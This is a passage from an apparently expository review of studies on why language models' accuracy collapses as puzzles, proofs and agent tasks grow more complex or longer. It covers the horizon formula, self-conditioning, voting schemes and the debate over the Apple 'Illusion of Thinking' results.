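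Guessing would produce exactly these figures. The model has to name only the next step, and B facts apply at the start, so a random choice among them is correct with probability 1/B. A guesser in the path task would have to get every step right, which is practically impossible on a long path. If a model solves a share k of the problems and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

A = k + (1 − k)/B, so k = (A − 1/B) / (1 − 1/B).

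With two branches, a model that solves none of the problems can score 50% by guessing, and one that scores 60% has solved only a fifth of them. GPT-4o had the highest apparent accuracy, but its answers averaged fewer than ten tokens (words or parts of words), far too few to write out a search.

The same correction changes the results of a test with yes-or-no answers. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues gave eight models a grammar (a set of replacement rules) and a string of symbols, and asked whether the grammar could produce the string. For example, with the rules S → A B, A → C D and B → E F, plus rules that turn C, D, E and F each into a different word, S can produce only one four-word string, and swapping two of its words makes it invalid. They generated 200 grammars with up to 500 rules that combine symbols, and strings of up to 50 symbols.

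The best model, o3, was right 70.4% of the time, compared with 59.2% for o4-mini and 53.9% for GPT-4.1. Since guessing gives 50%, the formula estimates that o3 solved about 41% of the problems without guessing, and GPT-4.1 solved 8%. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all the models were at or below chance as the number of combining rules approached 500. Accuracy also fell quickly with string length, with the turning point between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model.

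The amount of work the standard method needs grows with the cube of the string's length, so a string twice as long takes about eight times the work. But the models' written reasoning peaked early, at around a tenth of the permitted length, and then became shorter. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the reasoning of the GPT-4.1 models, which is fully visible. On longer strings, these models increasingly relied on irrelevant features, such as the string's length, instead of deriving the string from the rules. OpenAI does not show the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so the researchers infer the same change from the similar drop in the amount written, which is plausible but less direct.

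This study appeared in July 2026, but the researchers ran the OpenAI models in April and May 2025, so it covers the same generation of models as the Deep Reasoning Dataset. Its invalid strings were random sequences of symbols, which are easier to reject than strings that are almost valid. Petty and colleagues recommend using almost-valid strings to test stronger models.

### Whether real problems are this complex

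The の collapse at a lookahead of 100 matters more if real problems often reach that length of lookahead. Rameshkumar and colleagues measured lookahead in several large real networks, including a network of common-sense facts, part of the Wikidata knowledge base and a network of citations between papers. They treated each pair of nodes as a possible question. In the Wikidata network, and in a combined set of 24 others, a lookahead of 100 was at the 99th percentile, so only about 1% of questions would lie beyond the point where the reasoning models started to fail. The number of branches had a longer tail. A count of seven was at the 75th percentile, but some networks had nodes with thousands of outgoing links.

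The researchers conclude that most real cases lie within the range where reasoning models succeed, with a long tail outside it. This conclusion is fair for the networks if people's questions resemble random pairs of nodes, but it is much weaker for proofs. In NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs, the median length was 16 lines and the 75th percentile was 32. If accuracy collapses between 16 and 32 steps, between a quarter and a half of these proofs are too long for the models. The comparison is loose, though, because the number of lines in a published proof is not the same as lookahead in a puzzle with invented words.

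Rameshkumar and colleagues also tested models on the proofs themselves. They changed one detail in a proof, such as the direction of an inequality, and asked the models whether the proof was correct and, if not, which line was wrong. Accuracy dropped sharply on longer proofs. But the models also did poorly on some unaltered proofs, partly because the collection is noisy, so not every failure came from difficulty following a long argument.

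*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) avoided this noise by using small formal languages in which a computer can check every step. It tested 24 models on 15 tasks, including writing proofs, checking them and filling in missing steps. Every task fit within a few pages of text. The strongest models did well on several basic tasks but were far from solving the difficult ones, some of which no model solved.

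GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored between 87% and 92% on MATH-500. But when they had to write fairly simple proofs, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%. Three-quarters of the proof problems involve no more than three basic statements, each either true or false, so there are at most eight cases to consider. Each further statement would double the number of cases.

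Strict scoring can understate the quality of the reasoning behind such results. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a correct proof strategy but grouped three joined statements incorrectly, which the formal language treats as an error. Arkoudas and Batzoglou built a checker that tolerates such slips and reports the first serious mistake. Longer answers give a model more chances to make minor slips, so without such a checker, accuracy could fall with length even if the reasoning stayed sound.

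### What newer models do

Later models can solve more complex puzzles, but how much more complex depends on the kind of puzzle. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, gave six reasoning models nine kinds of puzzle at up to six levels of complexity and used a program to check every answer. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles overall and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. GPT-5 Pro still succeeded at level 5 or 6 on most kinds of puzzle, while the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 and Qwen Plus often collapsed between levels 1 and 3 on puzzles with many constraints or long plans. Averaged across models and puzzles, accuracy fell fastest between levels 3 and 4.

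In the water jug puzzle, a solver fills, empties and pours between two jugs to measure out a given amount. All six models solved levels 1 to 3, only Gemini 3 Pro solved level 4, and none solved level 5. In Boolean satisfiability, a solver sets each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Most models failed from level 3 onward, but GPT-5 Pro succeeded through level 6.

Some of the levels do not test the skill they appear to test. All six models solved Rubik's Cube at levels 1 to 3, and DeepSeek V3.2 also solved level 6, but the prompts included the moves that had scrambled the cube. Undoing those moves in reverse order solves it without any search. Nearly every model failed Sudoku at every level, and only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 succeeded at level 1. Any deviation from a fixed text format counted as a failure, so the Sudoku scores may understate what the models could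 do.

Utsho and colleagues define the point of collapse as the complexity at which accuracy falls fastest:

λ* = arg max<sub>λ</sub> |dAcc(λ)/dλ|.

Even a gently declining curve has such a point, so finding one is not evidence of a collapse. The researchers also did not raise the output limits at higher levels, and they counted unfinished answers as collapses. Their results also cast doubt on their explanation of which puzzles are hardest. They write that models get furthest on the Tower of Hanoi and that Rubik's Cube is among the first puzzles they fail. But only two models solved level 4 of the Tower of Hanoi, while several still did well on the cube at that level.

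The most recent model with a detailed complexity curve is GPT-5.5. *MechReasoner* (Gusicuma and Freitas, 2026) tested it and eight other models on 1,120 questions about 18 simple mechanisms, such as electrical circuits and masses that exchange heat. The questions use qualitative physics, which describes a quantity such as velocity only as negative, zero or positive. A simulator works out every state the mechanism can be in and every change that can follow. A question might ask which states are possible, or whether one condition always leads to another. One question of the second kind involved 3,888 possible changes.

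Gusicuma and Freitas sorted the questions in each of six types into four roughly equal groups, using a count that reflects complexity, such as the number of possible changes. GPT-5.5 answered 76.1% correctly in the simplest group and 38.0% in the most complex. Across all nine models, accuracy fell from 23.7% to 8.7%, and every model did worse in the most complex group than in the simplest.

An answer counted as correct only if every part of it was right. For four of the question types, the researchers also report how many of GPT-5.5's individual judgments were right.

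| Question type | Whole answers correct | Individual judgments correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which states are possible | 79.7% | 98.4% |
| Whether repairs work | 62.5% | 87.3% |
| Whether a sequence of events is possible | 36.0% | 89.2% |
| Whether one condition always leads to another | 23.1% | 65.6% |

This scoring makes the decline steeper when complex questions also have longer answers. The simplest repair questions list one plan, and the most complex list fifteen. A model that judged each plan correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get 95% of the one-plan questions right but only 46% of the fifteen-plan ones.

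Gusicuma and Freitas checked how much of the decline was associated with length. The odds of a correct answer fell by 56% from one group to the next, or by 38% after they adjusted for the length of the prompt and of the expected answer. Complexity therefore seems to matter beyond length, although the adjustment can't rule out other differences between the prompts. The researchers ran GPT-5.5 without tools, at low reasoning effort and with at most 20,000 tokens of output, so its accuracy would probably be higher under normal conditions. The questions contain everything needed to answer them, since a conventional program that read the same prompts and applied the stated rules solved all 1,120.

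### Gradual and abrupt declines

Whether a decline looks gradual or abrupt depends partly on the scale. Petty and colleagues found that accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of combining rules, so each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same number of points. On a linear scale, the same curve would drop steeply at first and then flatten. In the Tower of Hanoi, the shortest solution for n disks takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so adding a sixth disk raises the number of moves from 31 to 63, and accuracy that declines gradually with each added move can fall abruptly with each added disk.

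Averaging can hide abrupt declines. If a model's accuracy drops from 100% to zero at level 2 on one puzzle, at level 4 on another and at level 6 on a third, its average across the three falls in even steps. In the Gusicuma and Freitas study, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by 38 points overall, but the declines on individual question types ranged from 19.6 to 75.0 points. The path problems of Rameshkumar and colleagues give better evidence of an abrupt fall, because they involve a single kind of task and cover many levels of lookahead.

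In newer models, accuracy starts to fall at higher complexity. In 2023, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had the best result on NLGraph's hard problems, 83% for a yes-or-no answer. By 2025, o3-mini reached 99% while also giving the path. On the questions of Gusicuma and Freitas, o3 scored 32.2% overall and GPT-5.5 60.9%. GPT-5.5 did better on the most complex group than o3 did on the whole set, but its accuracy still fell by half from the simplest group to the most complex. GPT-5.5 ran at low effort, and developers have since released stronger models, so accuracy for today's best models probably starts to fall at higher complexity than in any of these experiments.

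## Why does near-perfect accuracy on short tasks not carry over to long ones?

Accuracy can fall with length even when a model knows how to do every step, because a long task offers more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, its step accuracy. Suppose also that p is the same at every step, that an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at another, and that the model never corrects an error. Its chance of finishing N steps without a mistake is then

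p × p × … × p = p<sup>N</sup>.

The horizon length, H<sub>s</sub>, is the number of steps at which this chance falls to a chosen level s. Setting p<sup>H</sup> equal to s and taking logarithms gives

H<sub>s</sub> = ln(s) / ln(p).

At even odds, where s is 0.5, a step accuracy of 99% gives a horizon of about 69 steps, and 99.9% gives about 693.

| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 90% success | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
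|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 1 step | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 99% |

A test of single steps barely separates a model that gets 99% of steps right from one that gets 99.9% right. On 100 one-step items, they average 99 and 99.9 correct answers. The 99% model gets a perfect score 37% of the time, which is also its chance of finishing a 100-step task, since both require 100 correct steps.

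Short-task scores overstate reliability on long tasks. A model that gets 99% of steps right fails 63% of 100-step tasks, and someone who needs 90% reliability can give it tasks of at most ten steps.

The same scores understate progress. When step accuracy p is near 100%, the horizon at even odds, meaning the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without error, is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p). Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the horizon ten times longer while adding less than a point to the score. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes this effect. Doubling the horizon from one step to two requires a 21-point rise in step accuracy, from 50% to 71%, but doubling it from 32 steps to 64 requires a rise of only about one point. A horizon that kept doubling at a steady pace, as METR has found for the length of software tasks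 measured in human working time, would look like a plateau on a test of single steps.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether step accuracy stays constant. To test only whether a model can carry out a plan, they designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the totals after those two words are 88 and 57. A step counts as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

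They gave the task to seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and told them to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models lasted longer, but step accuracy fell as the task went on.

The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly declined, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. They would have scored almost perfectly on a benchmark that tested lookup and addition separately.

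Step accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, but smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Errors in the history lowered accuracy even in the large models, and more errors lowered it further. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a conversation full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

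The reasoning models in the Qwen3 family did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer to those answers. Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not help. Asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, because rechecking used up space and sometimes introduced new errors. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked better, though it suits only tasks in which the latest total contains everything the model needs.

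Reasoning does not protect models from every kind of earlier mistake. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave reasoning models failed attempts at a problem and found that their new solutions tended to contain similar errors, even when the prompt labeled the attempt as incorrect. The effect was smaller in frontier models. The results of the two experiments may differ because a failed attempt contains reasoning that a model can follow, while a wrong total is only a number.

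Sinha and colleagues also measured how long a list of words a model could add up in a single answer while getting at least 80% of the totals right. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. The reasoning models of the time got much further:

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Step accuracy implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 99.99% |
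| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

If the formula holds, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by less than 0.2 points in step accuracy but by a factor of 18 in task length. The lengths are rough because the researchers made only 20 to 50 attempts with each frontier model, and the models date from 2025. Numbers can also be added in any order. When the researchers replaced the addition with a chain of matrix multiplications, reasoning again made a large difference, and models without reasoning could not multiply even two matrices.

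### How fast accuracy falls on different tasks

A model doesn't have one step accuracy for everything. Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, fitted the formula p<sup>N</sup> separately to three families of task:

- grid: the model rotates, shifts and swaps the entries of a 3×3 grid;
- variables: the model updates seven variables, which must always hold seven different digits;
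- social logic: ten agents form alliances and rivalries, and the model tracks every further relationship that each new one implies.

The tasks had 5 to 50 steps, with 40 problems per model at each length. The five models date from early 2025 or before and include no dedicated reasoning model, so their levels of accuracy are now history. The fitted values of p were:

| Model | Grid | Variables | Social logic |
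|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.929 | 0.987 | 0.863 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.930 | 0.950 | 0.736 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.924 | 0.955 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.634 | 0.767 | at most 0.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.688 | 0.634 | at most 0.5 |

These values imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an even chance of success at 53 steps on variables, 9 on the grid and fewer than 5 on social logic. Its results on one family of tasks would not have predicted its results on the others well, even at the same number of steps.

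Chapra and colleagues report that the formula explains more than 90% of the variation in accuracy on the grid and variable tasks. But it describes some individual curves badly, as a comparison of its predictions with the published results shows:

| Model and task | 5 steps: predicted, observed | 20 steps: predicted, observed | 50 steps: predicted, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, variables | 94%, 98% | 77%, 68% | 52%, 55% |
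| DeepSeek Chat, variables | 79%, 38% | 40%, 53% | 10%, 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, grid | 69%, 58% | 23%, 8% | 3%, 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, social logic | 48%, 35% | 5%, 0% | 0%, 5% |

With 40 problems per result, differences of 15 points can be noise. DeepSeek's 38% at five steps is too far below the predicted 79% to be due to chance. A constant error rate per step can't explain why a model fails most five-step problems and then does no worse at 20 steps. The fitted p summarizes such a curve, but the model's real accuracy per step may be quite different.

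Every model failed early on social logic. Of 2,000 attempts, 1,953 were wrong, and the best result at the shortest length was 35%. The horizon of fewer than five steps is an extrapolation, because the researchers did not test shorter problems. A step also involves more work here than in the other families. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and one new alliance can change how many of those pairs are related. A model that judged each pair correctly 99% of the time would get all 45 right only 64% of the time.

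The researchers think the early failures occur because the way language models process text is unsuited to this kind of nested relationship. Such a general claim has little support without results from reasoning models. The prompt also affected accuracy. Labeling each agent's position raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on 15-step problems from 0% to 20%, although that test used only 20 problems.

Scoring only the final answers also overstates what the models could do, because some correct answers followed steps that contained an error. This was true of 14.5% of correct answers across the whole benchmark. On social logic, it was true of 56% of Claude's correct answers and 62% of Gemini's. The researchers checked 20 of these social-logic cases by hand and found none in which the model had taken a valid alternative route, so they regard them as lucky guesses.

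### Several tasks in one prompt

According to the formula, adding tasks creates more chances to fail but leaves the accuracy on each task unchanged. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* that accuracy on each task falls too. They selected tasks that a model had solved in all three attempts, put 3 to 20 of them unchanged into one prompt, and graded each answer separately. The tasks did not depend on one another, so a mistake on one could not make the next one harder. The researchers also remeasured single-task accuracy in fresh runs, so that lucky successes during selection would not create an apparent decline.

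Accuracy fell on six of the eight datasets when several questions shared a prompt. The other two contained simple factual questions and yes-or-no questions that need little reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points with ten questions per prompt. With six per prompt, its accuracy on the full set fell only from 89.5% to 88.7%, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fell from 49% to 24%.

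The open models also reasoned less about each task when they had more of them. Li and colleagues compared the number of reasoning tokens a model spent on a task among k tasks, T(k), with the number it spent on the same task alone, T(1). The ratio approximately followed a power law:

T(k) / T(1) ≈ k<sup>m</sup>.

The median m was −0.54, which means that models used about 29% as much reasoning on a task in a group of ten as on the same task alone. They shortened their reasoning even though nearly all answers stayed well within the length limits. Li and colleagues call this implicit budgeting. Qwen3.8 27B, the newest open model they tested, cut back much less, with a median m of −0.15, or about 71% of the reasoning at ten tasks.

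When models were given tasks in a group, they cut their reasoning by about the same share on long and short tasks, but accuracy fell most on the tasks that had needed the most reasoning when given alone. This is probably because models usually reason more than they need to on easy tasks and can safely cut some of it, but have little to spare on hard ones. To test this, the researchers gave models one task at a time and stopped the reasoning at the length it had reached in the group. Accuracy fell in a similar pattern, which supports the view that shorter reasoning causes at least part of the decline. It also fell by more, probably because an abrupt stop does more damage than a shorter plan. In most datasets, fewer than 1% of answers reached a length limit, and unreadable answers were also rare, apart from one competition-math dataset and one model that often ignored the required format.

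Li and colleagues do not know why models shorten their reasoning, but training seems to affect how much this hurts accuracy. They compared three training stages of the open model OLMo 3 7B. All three shortened their reasoning by similar amounts, but the final stage, which used reinforcement learning, lost much less accuracy as a result. They tested only independent tasks of the same kind, so it is an open question whether the same thing happens across the connected steps of one long task. The reasoning models in the path and grammar experiments also wrote less as problems grew, which would fit that possibility.

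### Errors that persist and errors that get fixed

A model can fail a long task without its errors causing further errors. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3 8B, with reasoning switched off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code, add two numbers and report whether the code had appeared before. The model never got the count wrong in 8,000 steps, but its error rate for spotting repeated codes rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Much of the increase came from codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 records earlier, and from new codes that the model reported as repeats.

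Serval then raised one count in the model's history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and added one correctly each time, so its step accuracy remained perfect while every later count was wrong. When a reminder of the true count preceded each message, the model returned to it within two steps. In another test, irrelevant text before each record made the count go wrong in all 20 runs but had no clear effect on the sums. An overall success rate would not have shown whether an earlier error or distracting text was responsible for a wrong count. These results come from a single small model.

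Agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, can do worse or better than p<sup>N</sup> predicts. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) analyzed 23,392 runs and concluded that success usually declines faster than the formula predicts. For example, Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks, which implies 33.0% on tasks four times as long, but it solved 22.2% of them. This example may not be typical, because the average across all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, which is above the roughly 34% that the same calculation gives for the average.

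In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found success rates well above the prediction. Their agents requested and changed data in simulated online services, for instance by renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks, so the formula predicts a 35% success rate on chains of 20, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checked only the final result and the earlier results it depended on. Successful runs on these chains made a median of 14 calls to the services, so the agents probably skipped some of the nominal steps.

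Wan and colleagues also think that a model that succeeds on one subtask in a run is more likely to succeed on the others. Suppose a model makes no errors in half of its runs and has a step accuracy of 98% in the other half. Its average step accuracy is 99%, but it finishes 57% of 100-step tasks, rather than the 37% expected if every step had an independent 99% chance of success. Extrapolating from its single-step score would therefore underestimate its reliability on long tasks.

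Correcting mistakes also lengthens the horizon. If a model fixes a share c of its errors before they do any harm, its effective error rate per step is (1 − p)(1 − c). A model that is 99% accurate per step and fixes nine out of ten errors has the same horizon as one that is 99.9% accurate and fixes none. How often a model corrects its errors depends on the feedback it gets. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning when they rely only on their own judgment. The agents in APIFlow-Bench also had outside feedback, because a failed call returned an accurate error message.

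Agents can miss such feedback even when it is available. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the median run, the original error occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence of the error appeared before the final failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents notice a mistake and recover.

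The reason accuracy falls is much harder to identify in agents than in the running-sum task. As a run goes on, the history grows, mistakes accumulate, and the remaining work may be harder than the work already done. An agent's mistakes can also change its environment. If it deletes the wrong file, removing the error from its history does not bring the file back. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that earlier experiments inserted errors into histories that had no actual environment, so they could not separate the effect of reading about a mistake from the effect of its consequences.

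## Are the collapses real limits or products of the test?

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple published the best-known demonstration that reasoning models fail abruptly on harder puzzles. Critics soon replied that the test itself had caused the failures. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

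- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of N disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping: swap N red and N blue checkers on a line with one empty cell, by sliding and jumping forward. This takes (N + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: take N actors and their N agents across a river in a boat that holds two or three people. No actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
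- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

The main comparison was between reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same model: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on or off, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek V3. Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens and had 25 attempts at each size. A program checked every move, and one wrong move made the whole answer wrong.

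On small puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well as the reasoning versions or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning versions did better. On large ones, accuracy dropped to zero for both. The two kinds of model did about equally well on MATH-500, a common benchmark, when they could use the same number of tokens, so that benchmark would not have shown the difference on medium puzzles.

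Two further findings led Shojaee and colleagues to suspect a fundamental limit. The reasoning models wrote more reasoning as puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though most were far below the output limit. The models also collapsed at about the same puzzle size whether or not the prompt for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping included an algorithm for solving the puzzle.

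### Which objections survive

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment largely written by Claude Opus. Some of its objections are correct, although The Decoder reported that Lawsen later called the comment a joke full of errors.

The objection about output length mostly fails. A move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens, so a full solution takes about 10 · (2<sup>N</sup> − 1). That is 2,550 tokens for 8 disks and 40,950 for 12, both within the limit of 64,000. The first version of the comment assumed that models rewrite the whole list after each move, which would take about 5 · (2<sup>N</sup>)<sup>2</sup> tokens and exceed the limit at 7 disks. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and in the revised version Lawsen moved the estimate to an appendix and conceded that most models collapse well before they reach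 the token limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports no cut-off answers in tests with up to 8 disks, and models rarely reach their token limits on the Deep Reasoning Dataset either.

Lawsen's revised argument is that models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This probably explains some failures, but not the typical ones, which contain a wrong move that stopping early would not cause. With 8 disks, the first wrong move usually came after about 40 of 255 moves, and with 10 disks after about 100 of 1,023.

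Lawsen also points out that small errors add up over a long answer. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate if step accuracy stays constant. A model that succeeds 90% of the time would succeed 81% of the time with one more disk, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3%. The horizon formula therefore predicts a steep fall even if the model's reasoning is no worse on larger puzzles.

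Shojaee and colleagues reply that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of words. It failed at 8 disks, where it had solved 18.2% of puzzles with randomness. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but a model can also make mistakes without randomness, and those still accumulate.

Their other results are better evidence against the objection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks, which takes 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, the same accuracy per move would give it a 66% success rate with 8 disks, but its actual rate was close to zero. It must have made more errors per move on the larger puzzles, as models without reasoning did on long running sums.

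The objection to River Crossing is correct. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, and the original study counted every answer to those cases as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed them, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They note that most models failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

Lawsen found another mismatch in Blocks World. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any valid one, but the checker accepted any valid solution. Models may have wasted effort on a requirement that did not affect their scores. The published reply to critics does not address this.

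Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The models did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues rightly argue that the models have probably seen such programs in training, so writing one is no evidence that they can carry out the steps. Still, the result shows that a model can know a method and fail to carry it out step by step.

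### Splitting the puzzle into parts

If long answers were the only problem, models should do better when they can solve a puzzle in parts. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, July 2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Tower of Hanoi. Each prompt asked for a fixed number of moves, starting from the position the model had reached. In 10 trials at each puzzle size, the model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at 4 disks. The pair rarely broke the rules but often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

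Gemini did very well on solvable versions of River Crossing. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, the setting of the three-pair puzzle that most of the Apple study's models had failed. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three, because few sequences of moves lead to a solution. Five pairs is the most that can cross with a boat of that size. A larger puzzle can therefore be easier, so size alone is a poor measure of complexity here.

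Models can get much further on the Tower of Hanoi with smaller steps and repeated checks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, to solve the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call covered one move. The prompt contained a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position.

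The system asked for the same move several times, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were wrong more often. If a single answer is correct with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with one another, the correct answer wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

p<sup>k</sup> / (p<sup>k</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>).

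At p = 99.9% and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so the chance of finishing all the moves without an error is about 99.9%. Without voting, it would be almost zero. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method remains practical on very long tasks.

When Meyerson and colleagues tested models on isolated moves, each model's error rate stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. This suggests that the extra errors in a single long answer came from its length, not from the added disks. But the prompt supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested only whether models can carry out a plan.

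Voting works only if the correct answer is the most likely one. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that this isn't always true in Checker Jumping. o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got most moves right nearly every time, but they got a few wrong more than half the time. If a model gets a move right 40% of the time, a vote that ends when one answer is three votes ahead picks the correct move 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that further.

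On these hard steps, the models usually chose the right move but miscopied the board. o4-mini tended to drop a checker from a long row of identical red ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might prevent this, because models track the numbered disks in the Tower of Hanoi better, but they did not test the idea. If it works, part of the collapse in Checker Jumping comes from the notation.

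Their remedy gives the model more context. When the votes on a move disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before it. The system discards predictions that conflict with moves it has already accepted and votes among the rest. With 12 checkers of each color, o4-mini solved 56% of puzzles this way, compared with 16% by voting on isolated moves. With 17 of each color, GPT-5.2 solved 80%, but it used about 43.5 million tokens per puzzle to produce 323 moves, which a short program could print almost instantly.

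### Recovering a Boolean circuit

The puzzles above have well-known solutions, so it is hard to tell how much of a model's performance comes from reasoning and how much from memorization. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) avoids this problem by using a randomly generated formula, or circuit, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. The model has to recover the formula's next term from examples.

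Each term has one switch and three data bits drawn from a set of 12. A term equals 1 if its switch and its three data bits are all 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1, and 0 otherwise. At depth g, the model receives the first g terms and 32 rows of inputs with their outputs. In every row, the switches for those g terms are set at random, the switch for the next term is 1, and all later switches are 0.

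To find the next term, a solver has to:

1. work out the value of every known term in each row and add these values together;
2. subtract that sum from the row's output, which leaves the value of the next term;
3. find the three data bits that explain those values, using the fact that all three must be 1 whenever the term is 1.

For example, if the known terms in a row add up to 1 and the output is 0, the next term must be 1, because 1 + 1 = 0.

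This design blocks the obvious shortcuts. The known terms give no clue to the next one, because the generator chooses every term independently. The examples are of little use without the known terms, because each known term that is switched on acts like a nearly fair coin flip that may reverse the output. Let ρ be the probability that a term equals 1 when its switch is on. With m known terms switched on, someone who ignores them can guess the value of the next term from one row's output with an advantage over chance of only

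½ · |1 − 2ρ|<sup>m</sup>.

Koplow and colleagues choose the data so that ρ is close to one half, and the advantage shrinks to almost nothing after a few terms. The proof covers one row at a time and does not exclude shortcuts that combine rows. In simulations, solvers with incomplete information failed at depths of 31 and above but could sometimes succeed at lower depths. A correct answer at depth 15 is therefore weaker evidence than one at depth 31 that a model used all the known terms.

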